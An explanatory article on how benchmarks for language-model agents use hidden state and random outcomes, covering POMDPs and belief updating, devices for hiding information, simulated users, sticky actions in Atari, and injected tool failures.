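# Partial observability and stochastic outcomes in benchmarks for language-model agents

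## What hidden state and random outcomes are, and why benchmark designers use them

Partial observability and stochastic outcomes are properties of some simulated environments used to test language-model agents. An environment is partially observable when the agent's observations do not reveal its whole state. For example, the agent may have to open a drawer to find out whether the object it needs is inside. Outcomes are stochastic when the same action in the same state can lead to different results, as when a command to switch off the lights sometimes gets lost on the network. Benchmark designers use both properties to test whether an agent can explore, remember what it has found and revise its beliefs.

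A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, take actions as well as write text. The model reads a task, writes an action (a click, a command, a call to another program), reads the result and writes the next action. One run through a task is called an episode. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode as starting with a user's request and ending when the agent gives its final answer or reaches its step limit. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for grading them. Its score is usually the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

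### A key in one of two rooms

The standard mathematical model of acting with hidden state and random transitions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the model from operations research to artificial intelligence. Researchers now usually describe an agent's environment as a POMDP. For example, the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the environment of a language-model agent this way.

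For example, an agent might stand in the hall of a house with two rooms, A and B, one of which contains a key. The agent can open either door, or first look through the frosted glass, which gives the right impression 80% of the time.

| Part of the POMDP | In the house |
|---|---|
| States | The key is in A, or the key is in B |
| Actions | Look, open door A, open door B |
| Transition probabilities, T(s'\|s,a): the chance of landing in state s' after action a in state s | Looking leaves the key where it is; opening a door ends the episode |
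| Observations | "It seems to be in A", "it seems to be in B" |
| Observation probabilities, O(o\|s',a): the chance of seeing o after action a has led to s' | A look names the right room with probability 0.8 |
| Reward | +10 for the right door, −10 for the wrong one, −1 for each look |

The key's position is the hidden state, a fact that affects the outcome and that the agent cannot see. A misleading look is observation noise, because the agent gets a wrong impression while the key stays put. If the door stuck one time in ten, that would be a slip, a random failure of an action to have its intended effect. Slips are part of the transition probabilities. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "turn off lights" command that works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the lights on.

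### How a belief changes

An agent that cannot see the state can still keep track of how likely each possibility is. Its belief state, written b, is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, given everything it has observed and done so far. After an action a and an observation o, the new belief b' follows from Bayes' rule:

b'(s') ∝ O(o|s',a) Σ T(s'|s,a) b(s)

The sum over all the old states s gives the probability of each new state after the action. The factor O then weights that probability by how likely the observation is in the new state. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results still have to be divided by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

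In the house example, the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each room. It looks, and the key seems to be in A. Looking doesn't move anything, so the sum leaves both probabilities at 0.5. The weights are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for B, and dividing by their total of 0.50 gives A a probability of 0.80. If a second look, with an independent chance of error, also points to A, the weights are 0.64 and 0.04, and the probability of A rises to 0.94. If the second look points to B instead, the probability of each room returns to 0.5.

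Suppose now that somebody else in the house moves the key to the other room one time in ten, just before the second look. The sum now changes the belief from 0.80 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a second look that points to A raises it only to 0.92. Two textbook examples show the same effect more strongly. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, places an agent in a corridor of four squares, with the goal in the third. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the other three and can tell only whether it has reached the goal. If every move works, an agent that takes two steps to the right without meeting the goal must be in the last square. In the later paper, Kaelbling and her co-authors let one move in ten go the wrong way, and after the same two steps the agent is only 74% sure that it is there.

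The belief state matters because it is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail of the past would help it choose. Most language-model agents do not compute one. They act on the full history, a growing text of every action and observation. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) attributes their failures to this, arguing that reasoning over raw text cannot replace Bayesian updating. That claim is too strong, because the full history contains all the evidence that goes into the belief, though the model may not do the updating, or may not do it reliably. Some evidence suggests that a shorter record helps. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to keep a note of its progress and a few selected observations in place of the whole history, and across eight environments the average episode length fell from 13.0 steps to 9.5. Their record contains no probabilities,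 though, so the result supports shortening the record more than it supports Bayesian updating.

### What a look is worth

Looking lowers the score by 1 and does not bring the agent closer to the key. It is an information-gathering action, which an agent takes for what it reveals. An agent that opens a door without looking gains 10 half the time and loses 10 half the time, so it averages 0. An agent that looks once and then opens the door that looking indicates averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5.

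Extra looks can reduce what an agent earns. An agent that always looks twice and then opens the likelier door earns only 4, because the second look subtracts 1 from the reward without improving the choice. If the two looks agree, the agent opens the door it would have opened anyway, and if they disagree, it is back to guessing. Under the best policy, the agent uses the results to decide when to stop, and keeps looking until one room is two reports ahead of the other. This takes about 2.9 looks on average and earns about 5.9.

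The same stopping rule solves Kaelbling and colleagues' version of the "tiger problem", a well-known POMDP exercise. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides a reward of 10. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100, while listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45. The best long-run policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard twice more on one side than on the other. When listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead grows to five. Making observations less reliable therefore requires the agent to remember more and wait longer before acting, even if the rest of the task is unchanged.

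### Open-loop and closed-loop policies

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An open-loop policy follows a fixed sequence or routine regardless of what the agent observes, while a closed-loop policy uses the agent's observations to choose the next action. In the house example, "look, then open A" is open-loop and averages −1, because looking lowers the score and the agent ignores what it sees. The best open-loop policy is to open either door immediately, which averages 0. Using its observations raises the agent's average from 0 to 5.9.

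The gap in that example comes entirely from hidden state, because the agent's actions have no random effects on the world. Random outcomes can also create a gap when nothing is hidden. In an example from Kochenderfer's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2015), an agent chooses "up" or "down" twice. Starting with "down" always earns 20. Starting with "up" leads to one of two states with equal probability. To earn 30, the second choice must be "up" in one state and "down" in the other, and the wrong choice earns nothing. A fixed plan that starts with "up" earns 15 on average, so the best fixed plan starts with "down" and earns 20. An agent that sees which state it has reached before choosing again can start with "up" and earn 30 every time.

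Neither hidden state nor random outcomes guarantee such a gap. Cassandra and colleagues describe a grid of sixteen squares that all look alike, except for the goal in the bottom right corner. The agent doesn't know where it is, but it can still follow the best policy, which is to alternate "down" and "right" until it reaches the goal. A benchmark built on that grid would be partially observable, but it would only test whether an agent can repeat two moves.

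### Why designers hide and randomise

A memorised plan can succeed if the agent sees everything and each action has one certain result, a weakness already known from Atari games. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that when the starting state is known and actions are deterministic, an agent can follow a fixed sequence of actions without feedback. A language model might have met such a sequence in its training text, or a developer might have tuned the agent on the same tasks. Success on a fully visible, deterministic task is therefore not evidence of exploration or belief tracking, because the task requires neither. Hiding a key does not make exploration necessary if the key is always in the same room, because an agent that has met the task before can know where it is. If the room is chosen at random for each episode, no fixed sequence finds the key more than half the time.

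ALFWorld, a benchmark of household chores described in text, scatters objects at random and hides them in containers that the agent must open. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of a new planning method on ALFWorld's 134 standard tasks. The researchers switched off the part of their system that reuses past experience, reasoning that old trajectories are a poor guide once the objects have moved. Their results support this only partly. ExpeL, a rival method that retrieves written lessons from earlier attempts, scored lower than ReCAP, another rival, with one language model (75% against 82%) but slightly higher with the two others. Random placement makes a memorised route useless, but lessons about where things tend to be may well still help.

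### The price in noisier scores

When nothing in a test is random, a second run repeats the first. Random outcomes can make the runs differ, and they add to the randomness that agent benchmarks often already have. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) treats each score as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer. When the task is fixed, the other three can each introduce randomness.

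Randomness in an agent's run can come from the environment or from the model's sampling. Designers add chance on purpose only in the environment, though slow servers and changing websites also add some that nobody planned. Sampling adds chance because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and draws from them, with a setting called temperature controlling how freely it draws. Temperature 0 should remove this randomness by making the model always take the most likely word, but in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) still saw scores change from run to run at that setting. They attribute the changes partly to rounding and to the way servers batch requests.

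The grader is the third source of variation, at least where another language model judges the result. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools and images, had the judge grade the same recorded episodes three times. The success rate varied with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points for one agent and 0.79 for another. Repeating the whole run three times gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 for the same two agents. Three repeats are too few to say whether the grading or the runs vary more, but the grader clearly contributes.

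A success rate is an estimate, and its standard error measures how far it typically falls from the true rate. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of independent episodes. At p = 0.5, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for 50 episodes and about 22 points for 5. The usual 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so for an agent that succeeds in 25 of 50 episodes it runs from about 36% to 64%. Because the formula assumes independent episodes, ten attempts at each of five tasks do not count as attempts at 50 separate tasks.

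In the house with the key, an agent that looks once and acts on what it sees finds the key 80% of the time, and one that guesses finds it 50% of the time. Over five episodes, the careful agent has a 26% chance of finding the key at most three times, and the guesser has a 19% chance of finding it at least four times. The guesser will therefore often score at least as well as the careful agent over five episodes. With fifty episodes each, the expected gap of 30 percentage points is more than three times its standard error.

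## How state is hidden from the agent

Li and colleagues list observability as one of eight attributes on which agent environments differ. The table lists six ways designers can restrict it, each of which requires something different of the agent. An agent that sees a maze through a small window mainly has to remember what it has already seen. If a customer has not mentioned an order number, the agent has to ask for it.

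| Device | What the agent cannot see | What reveals it | Adjustable settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited view | The map beyond a small window | Moving | Window size, map size |
| Closed places | The contents of rooms, containers or documents | Entering, opening or reading | Number of places, step limit |
| Undisclosed rules | What an action does, and under what conditions | Trying it | Number of conditions, number of trials |
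| Misleading symptoms | The cause behind the readings | Further readings | Noise rate, time until the causes separate |
| Private knowledge | What a user or another agent knows | Asking | Number of facts held back |
| Information for sale | Any of the above | Paying | Price |

### A limited view

*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) places an agent on a map of 19 × 21 characters and reveals only the 5 × 5 square around it, about 6% of the total. As the agent moves and uncovers more, the cells it has seen stay on the map and question marks stand for the rest. The agent always knows its own coordinates.

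A persistent map of this kind removes most of the need for memory. The walls never move and the agent knows where it stands, so the current map contains everything that earlier observations revealed about the layout. An agent that forgot the whole episode so far could still choose its next move as well as one that remembered it. The map serves as a belief state, which the environment's program keeps up to date. The task still tests whether the agent heads for unexplored areas and chooses a sensible route. Sandfuchs et al. found that longer histories made the models go round in circles, so they relied on the map and gave the models only the current version and the previous one.

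The grid game in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) is harder for the agent. It receives the current window onto the grid and a short record of recent actions and events, but no map. If it passes a locked door before it has the keys, it has to remember the way back. Two corridors can look identical through the window, and the agent can tell them apart only by keeping track of its own moves.

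A limited viewing window fails to hide state when it is large relative to the map. Every map in that game has an outer ring of wall, so the smallest map, 6 × 6, has only 16 interior cells. An agent with a 5 × 5 window sees all 16 from any of the four middle cells. On the 10 × 10 map, the same window covers at most 25 of the 64 interior cells.

### Places the agent must open or enter

Text games such as TextWorld, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld can hide facts until the agent enters the right room or opens the right drawer. A capable agent remembers which drawers it has tried. If a key is equally likely to be in any of ten drawers, an agent that never reopens a drawer needs 5.5 tries on average to find it, while one that picks a drawer at random each time needs 10.

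This kind of search requires little judgement if the agent has time to look everywhere. With ten drawers and a limit of ten openings, opening them from left to right always finds the key. With a limit of five, that routine succeeds only 50% of the time, and if a note elsewhere in the house named the right drawer, an agent that read it would do better. Common sense can also replace searching. A model that looks for the milk in the fridge may be drawing on its training text, so finding the milk is weak evidence of how well it explores.

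A benchmark can hide information in documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents as customer-service staff of an imaginary bank with 698 internal documents. The agent reads and changes the bank's records through commands called tools. It starts with 14 tools and can use each of another 51 only after finding that tool's name in the documents. The agent therefore has to discover which tools are available as well as what it should do.

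### Rules the agent must find by experiment

An agent can see an object without knowing what it does. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid contains "rule tiles" that change when the agent interacts with them. The instructions list what a tile may become (a key, an empty cell or a hazard) but not the conditions. If the agent's energy is high, the tile becomes a key half the time. If its energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard. Otherwise it becomes an empty cell. To learn these rules, the agent would have to try tiles at different energy levels and in different surroundings and compare the results.

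Such a rule is hard to learn from a few trials. An agent that tries two tiles at high energy has a one-in-four chance of getting no key, and could then reasonably conclude that the tiles are useless. The chance of such bad luck falls below 5% only after five failures in a row. The default map supplies only two of the three keys that the agent needs, so an agent that gives up on the tiles can lose the game. If the designer allows too few trials, a low score may reflect bad luck more than poor reasoning. The opposite problem arises when the rule matches ordinary experience, such as water putting out fire, because a model doesn't need an experiment to learn it.

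### Symptoms that mislead

Sometimes the agent receives many readings but cannot see what causes them. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), an agent manages an importer's orders for 26 weeks while problems at ports, suppliers and a canal are hidden from it. The readings mislead the agent in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

Waiting times at the port are noisy, with random scatter about as large as the few days' difference between a clear port and one that is starting to fill up. Averaging reduces this noise, since the mean of four independent readings has half the error of one. Averaging cannot correct the supplier's scorecard, which is biased and always shows the supplier one grade better than it is. The agent has to compare the scorecard with other evidence, such as how much of its last order from the supplier was shipped. A healthy supplier ships the whole order,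 a wobbling one about half, and a failing one nothing.

The canal readings are exact but ambiguous. Suppose the agent knows that the canal is in a "watch" stage, when trouble may be on the way. In the following week, the canal closes with probability 0.50, and a false alarm occurs with probability 0.20. Both events cause the same collapse in the number of passing ships. A low count rules out a quiet week, so the agent should put the probability of a closure at 0.50/0.70 = 0.71 and that of a false alarm at 0.29. Counting the ships again would not help, because the count is already exact. A week later, the count returns to normal if there was a false alarm and stays low if the canal is closed.

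An able agent keeps both explanations in mind during that week. It might send its next order around Africa, which costs $6 a unit instead of $4 but avoids the canal, and return to the canal if the count recovers. The ambiguity would test nothing if both causes required the same response. If no later reading distinguished the two causes, the agent could only act on how likely each one was.

### What a user or another agent knows

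In the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or only the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The agent has to learn these preferences by talking to the customer, and it can read the shop's database only through tools.

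*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes τ-bench as a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the database and the user. The database tools are deterministic, but the user's replies are sampled from a language model. If the instruction leaves out how the customer wants to pay, the simulated customer may choose differently each time, and a correct agent can fail because the final database does not match the expected one. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions until each allowed only one correct outcome. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those that the agent rarely or never solved.

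In the telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the customer's phone has a fault, and only the customer can inspect the phone or change its settings. The agent has to ask, for example, whether airplane mode is on. The paper models this as a decentralised POMDP, in which several parties act and each sees only part of the state. When the agent instead received a summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself, the success rate was 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini. Hidden information may not explain the whole difference, because the agent in the normal version also has to persuade the customer to carry out each step.

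Newer models do much better on these tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks in 2025. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) reports between 83% and 97% for GPT-5.5, depending on which model played the customer. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has corrected tasks in the older domains for a new version, τ³-Bench, so old and new scores are not strictly comparable.

A simulated customer can spoil a test by volunteering information that the agent should have to ask for. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks. All seven were explicitly told to wait until the agent asked for information, but volunteering it early was still the most common fault, with 480 cases. One customer, for example, opened the conversation by giving a name and a phone number. The success rate was only about 4 points lower with such disclosures than without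 them. In successful episodes, however, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer had disclosed too much, so it earned the same score for gathering less information. The counts are approximate because one language model both wrote and applied the criteria for these faults, and a single person checked only a small sample.

Across the seven simulators, the agent's average score ranged from 64% to 80%. Early disclosure probably explains little of that range. Customers who abandoned their goal had a much larger effect, lowering the success rate by about 52 points. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an extreme form of early disclosure called front-loading, in which the customer states every requirement in the first two messages. The agent then has little reason to ask anything.

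Designers can limit what the agent learns from a simulated user by restricting what that user may discuss. In *MultiVerse* (2026), the simulated user holds a short list of facts, 268 in total across 199 tasks. It answers direct questions about those facts and declines all others, so the agent cannot ask it for something the agent should look up. The median is one fact per task, so the typical task tests whether the agent notices missing information more than whether it can conduct a long interview. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) also restricts its simulated user, because the agent has to infer the user's preferences and a careless remark could reveal them.

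Barres and colleagues instead tied the customer to the simulated phone, whose settings determine what the customer can observe. Their reviewers found simulator errors in 16% of the telecom conversations, compared with 40% and 47% in the older retail and airline tasks. The telecom and retail figures come from only 50 conversations each, and the tasks differ in other ways, so the phone may not account for the whole difference. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports only 4 wrong replies out of 312, but the share of conversations with at least one error would be higher.

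A simulated customer who waits for questions may be unrealistic, since many real people give their name and number straight away. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. A reticent customer is useful for testing how well an agent asks questions, but predicting how the agent will do with the public requires a lifelike customer, and the same simulator may not serve both purposes.

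### Information for sale

When looking reduces the reward, the agent has to decide how much information is enough. In the two-room house, the right door adds 10 to the reward, the wrong door subtracts 10, and each look subtracts 1. The best policy depends on the size of the penalty for looking.

| Price of a look | Best policy | Average number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | Open a door at once | 0 |
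| 1.45 to 6 | Look once | 1 |
| 0.46 to 1.45 | Look until one room is two reports ahead | 2.9 |
| 0.13 to 0.46 | Look until one room is three reports ahead | 4.8 |

An agent that looks five times is careful if the penalty per look is 0.3 but wasteful if it is 3. The value of a look also depends on what the agent already believes. If the agent would otherwise open the likelier door, learning the key's position with certainty raises its expected reward by 10 when it has no idea where the key is, by 4 when it is 80% sure, and by about 1.2 when it is 94% sure.

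The agent in Deb and Krishnan's benchmark can pay $30 for a briefing that reveals the true state of the canal, or $25 for an audit of its main supplier. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, so the briefing pays for itself if it prevents a shortage of two units. The benchmark cannot show whether an agent buys the right amount of information, because its reference policy, the computed agent used for comparison, never buys either.

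In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's benchmark, an agent can use energy to widen its view for one step or to reveal hidden cells nearby. Low energy makes its moves fail more often and changes what the rule tiles do, so how much harm it does to use energy on looking depends on what the agent still has to do. τ-bench, by contrast, does not penalize questions, even unnecessary ones, because the reward depends only on the final database and on what the agent has told the customer. It can still test whether an agent knows when to ask.

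### Hidden facts that stay fixed and hidden facts that change

Hidden state can be fixed for a whole episode, as when a key stays in one room of a house. A reliable observation of fixed state remains true, so the agent has to discover each fact only once. *SeekerGym*, in which an agent sends search queries to recover the passages of an article, combines fixed and changing state. The collection of texts and the set of relevant passages stay the same during an episode, while the record of what the agent has retrieved grows with each query.

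An agent can track the changes it makes itself. In τ-bench, only tool calls alter the database, so an agent that remembers what it has read and changed does not need to reread a record. In STOCKTAKE, the ports, suppliers and canal change from week to week whatever the agent does, so old readings go out of date.

If an agent has seen for certain which of two rooms holds a key, and somebody then moves the key to the other room with probability 0.1 at each step, the chance that the key is where the agent saw it falls to 0.90 after one step, 0.76 after three and 0.55 after ten. After ten steps the observation is little better than a guess, and an able agent looks again. A persistent map can mislead the agent in such a world if it shows old observations as current. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's game, hazards spread, so a cell that was safe when the agent passed it may not be safe on the way back.

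### Adjusting the difficulty

Numerical settings let a designer produce easier and harder versions of one task, but even a low noise rate per cell can make most views wrong. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka draw the noise rate for each game from between 0 and 0.2 per cell. At a rate of 0.1, an average of 2.5 of the 25 cells in a view are wrong, and the whole view is correct only 7% of the time. At 0.2, an average of five cells are wrong, and a fully correct view almost never occurs. A second look can correct the first if the program draws new errors for every view, but not if each cell keeps the same error throughout.

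In the same game, raising the share of hidden cells changes what the map contains as well as how much of it the agent can see. This is because the program doesn't set a hidden cell's contents until the agent pays to reveal it. The program then draws them at random, and the cell may be a key, a hazard or empty floor.

Settings also affect one another. A wider window makes buying a wider view less useful, and a higher noise rate can make a second look worth buying. To find out what made a task harder, a designer has to change one setting at a time and check how the best policy changes.

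### Missing information and long context

Information is missing when it is not in the agent's input, so the agent has to act to get it. With long context, the information is in the input, but the model has to find it among a lot of other text. Benchmarks easily mix the two problems because each observation becomes part of the history. For example, a fact that the agent had to discover at step 3 is buried in a long record by step 80, and the agent has to find it there.

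Shi and colleagues' bank allows a direct comparison. They gave agents the same tasks with different access to the 698 documents.

| Access to the documents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only the documents needed for the task (GPT-5.2) | 32.7% |
| Search through all documents from a command line (GPT-5.2) | 25.5% |
| All documents in the prompt (GPT-5.2) | about 12% |
| No documents (average of all models) | about 2% |

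Putting every document in the prompt left none hidden, but GPT-5.2 then solved only about half as many tasks as when it had to search. The documents total about 195,000 tokens (word fragments). For this model, reading all that text was a bigger obstacle than having to search it.

GPT-5.2 scored about 7 points lower when it had to search for documents than when it was given the right ones, and the average drop across the tested models was 13 points. Even with the right documents, GPT-5.2 failed two tasks in three. Those failures had other causes, such as complicated bank rules or the need to find out what the customer wanted. A low score on this benchmark therefore does not by itself show that an agent searches badly.

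*SeekerGym* provides similar evidence from four older models. When the models were given a list of the distinct passages found so far instead of the full history of queries and results, the average share of relevant passages they found rose from 33% to 46%. Everything on the list was already in the history, so the improvement came from how the information was presented.

A designer can separate the effects of hidden state and long context by giving the agent the hidden facts in a short note at the start. If the success rate rises, the agent was failing some tasks because it had to find those facts or keep track of them. Placing the same note in a long stretch of irrelevant text then shows how much long context alone lowers the success rate.

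## How outcomes are made random

Atari games show why a benchmark may need randomness. The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers, so in almost every game of the Arcade Learning Environment, the program through which AI agents play Atari games, the same joystick moves always led to the same score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how well an agent could do by exploiting this predictability.

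### The Brute and sticky actions

Their test case was the Brute, an algorithm that stores every sequence of actions and observations it has encountered in a branching tree. It replays the best sequence found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. They compared it with DQN, a neural network that learns to choose moves from the screen image. After 50 million frames of play, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders, but far less on the other three games. In an earlier comparison that used a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Because the Brute mostly replays stored actions, these results showed that a high score was weak evidence that an agent was responding to the game.

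Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as a remedy. In each frame, there is a 0.25 probability that the environment repeats the previous action instead of executing the one the agent just chose.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix and 62% on Beam Rider. DQN lost 11% and 3%, less than the typical spread between its training runs. A single repeated move can produce a sequence that the Brute has never stored, which makes the rest of its recorded plan useless. DQN instead chooses its next move based on the new screen.

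Sticky actions disturb a responsive agent very little. A new action takes effect k frames late with probability 0.75 × 0.25^k, so it takes effect immediately 75% of the time, and the average delay is a third of a frame. Many agents choose a new action only every four frames, and the chance that a choice never takes effect is then 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. According to *Environment Specifications*, part of the Farama Foundation's documentation for the Atari software, 0.25 was the highest repeat probability at which human testers noticed no lag.

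Other ways of adding chance had drawbacks. If only the start is random, as when the agent must wait a random number of frames, the rest of the game stays deterministic and methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing the agent's action with a random one can be too harsh. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, the player can lose a life from one wrong hop. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge can protect itself by choosing to do nothing before it lands.

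Sticky actions then became the recommended setting. The Atari software has turned them on by default since version 0.5.0, and Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) did the same in their research toolkit, *Dopamine*. They found that sticky actions usually lowered scores, but that Rainbow, a successor to DQN, still did better than DQN. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) still uses a repeat probability of 0.25 on 57 games.

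Not all Atari evaluations use sticky actions, however. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* describes a version without them as the most popular. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) switches them off in its main evaluation so that random action repeats do not obscure the effect of deliberate changes to the games. Atari scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers state the setting.

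### Random devices for language-model agents

Sticky actions, which sometimes repeat an agent's previous action, suit a joystick that the agent moves many times a second. A language-model agent may issue only a dozen commands in an episode, and repeating one could mean booking the same flight twice. Designers of benchmarks for these agents mostly use other methods to make outcomes random.

In the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, the agent must cross a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into holes. Outcomes are random because the agent can slip. By default, it moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and slides to each side with probability 1/3. A designer can raise the chance of the intended move. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) had language models play the game and stated the slip probability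 in the prompt.

The slip rule changes which move is best. On the standard 4 × 4 map, one square on the left edge has a hole directly to its right. An agent there that aims down, towards the goal, falls into the hole one time in three. If it aims left, at the edge of the map, it stays where it is or slides up or down, so it avoids the hole. An able agent therefore has to plan for slips as well as recover from them.

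The choice of score also matters. Gross and colleagues measured the probability of falling into the water, and one model scored 0, the best possible result. But its choices could take it to only four of the 16 squares, so it never reached the goal.

**Random starts and generated instances.** The Frozen Lake program can also generate a new random map, always with a path to the goal, so the agent cannot rely on a solution memorised from training text. This does not force the agent to react to anything, because if it sees the whole map and the lake is not slippery, it can plan its route at the start and follow it blindly. If the agent gets several attempts at the same map, it can also record a successful route and replay it, as the Brute did.

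**Some random events occur whatever the agent does.** In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games that *β-DQN* (2025) uses, objects appear at random times. The canal closures in STOCKTAKE are a similar device for language models. Because the agent's actions don't affect these events, a designer can draw them all in advance as an event tape and give every agent the same tape.

A benchmark can change the rules during an episode, for example by requiring two keys for a door that used to need one. If the change always comes at step 10, an agent that has met the task before can prepare for it. Making the change occur with probability 0.1 at each step keeps the average wait at ten steps but makes the exact timing unpredictable, with about half of the changes coming within the first seven steps.

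A simulated rule change tests adaptation only if it lasts. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) made a tool reject a call as if one of its parameters had been renamed. The fault occurred only once per episode, so the old name worked again on the next call. An agent that repeated its call would succeed, while one that looked for the new name would be searching for something that did not exist. If the change had lasted, repeating the call would have failed.

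**Injected tool failures.** A layer of software between the agent and its tools can intercept calls and return an error or a wrong value. This lets a designer add randomness to an existing benchmark without rewriting its tasks. But a failure tied to a particular tool happens only if the agent calls that tool. In Kraishan's experiment, timeouts occurred in 99% of the trials meant to include them, but missing tools occurred in only 71% of theirs and renamed parameters in 74%. The analysis excluded trials in which the planned failure did not occur, so the agents' choices partly determined which trials counted.

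### What slips do to a plan

Suppose that a task requires n steps in order, that each attempt at a step fails independently with probability p, and that a failed attempt changes nothing. An agent that follows its plan without checking succeeds only if every step works the first time, which has probability

(1−p)^n.

An agent that checks each result can repeat a failed step. Let E be the average number of attempts that one step takes. The agent always makes one attempt, and with probability p it is then back where it started, so E = 1 + pE. Solving for E gives

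E = 1/(1−p).

For p = 0.3, this is 1.43 attempts per step.

| Steps in the task | Success of an unchecked plan (p = 0.3) | Average attempts with checking and retries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 17% | 7.1 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 14.3 |
| 20 | 0.08% | 28.6 |

The agent that retries always finishes eventually if there is no step limit, but it may run out of steps under a limit even if it checks every outcome perfectly. If a task needs ten successful steps and each attempt slips with probability p = 0.3, this agent finishes within 15 attempts 72% of the time and within 20 attempts 98% of the time. A designer who adds slips to a task and keeps the old step limit may therefore lower the score of an agent that does everything right.

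An agent can sometimes overcome slips without observing. If repeating an action is harmless, the agent can follow a fixed plan that performs every action three times. Each step then fails with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, and all ten steps succeed with probability 0.973¹⁰, or 76%. The plan takes 30 actions and uses no observations. This works for a command such as "turn the lamp on", but it fails for a toggle switch and could make a payment more than once. Checking is worthwhile when repeats are harmful or the step limit is tight.

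The retry formula does not apply to Frozen Lake, because a slip there moves the agent to another square. The agent has to choose again from its new position, and the same move may now be dangerous.

### Announced and silent failures

An agent can retry only if it knows that something went wrong. An announced failure comes with an error message, such as "request timed out". In a silent failure, the reply looks normal, but either the action did not happen, as in some experiments with ALFWorld, or it happened and the reply contains a wrong value.

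Silent failures are harder for agents to notice than announced ones. Kraishan found that agents treated an announced failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a silently altered value as a problem in 58.8%. The agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials where nothing had gone wrong, so some apparent detections of altered values may be false alarms.

A benchmark that grades only the final state can miss the harm that a silent failure does. With an altered value, Kraishan's agents ended in the same state as in a fault-free run 60% of the time, while two fault-free runs agreed only slightly more often, 63% of the time. For example, an agent that reads a wrong account balance and passes it on to the customer leaves the database correct. To count this as an error, the designer also has to grade what the agent tells the customer.

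A silent failure is a fair test only if the agent has a way to detect it. An agent can detect a fuel reading above the tank's capacity because the two numbers conflict. But a price that is 10% too high may not conflict with anything the agent has seen. The agent could then find the error only by requesting the price again, and only if the program draws a new error for each call.

### Failures that leave the task solvable and failures that do not

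Retrying makes sense if a tool's fault is temporary but wastes time if it is permanent, and an agent often cannot tell which it is. Suppose a tool has a 5% chance of being permanently broken, and a working tool fails 30% of the time with the same error message. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the tool is broken rises to 15% after one failure, 37% after two, 66% after three and 87% after four. A capable agent would therefore retry a few times and then try another approach.

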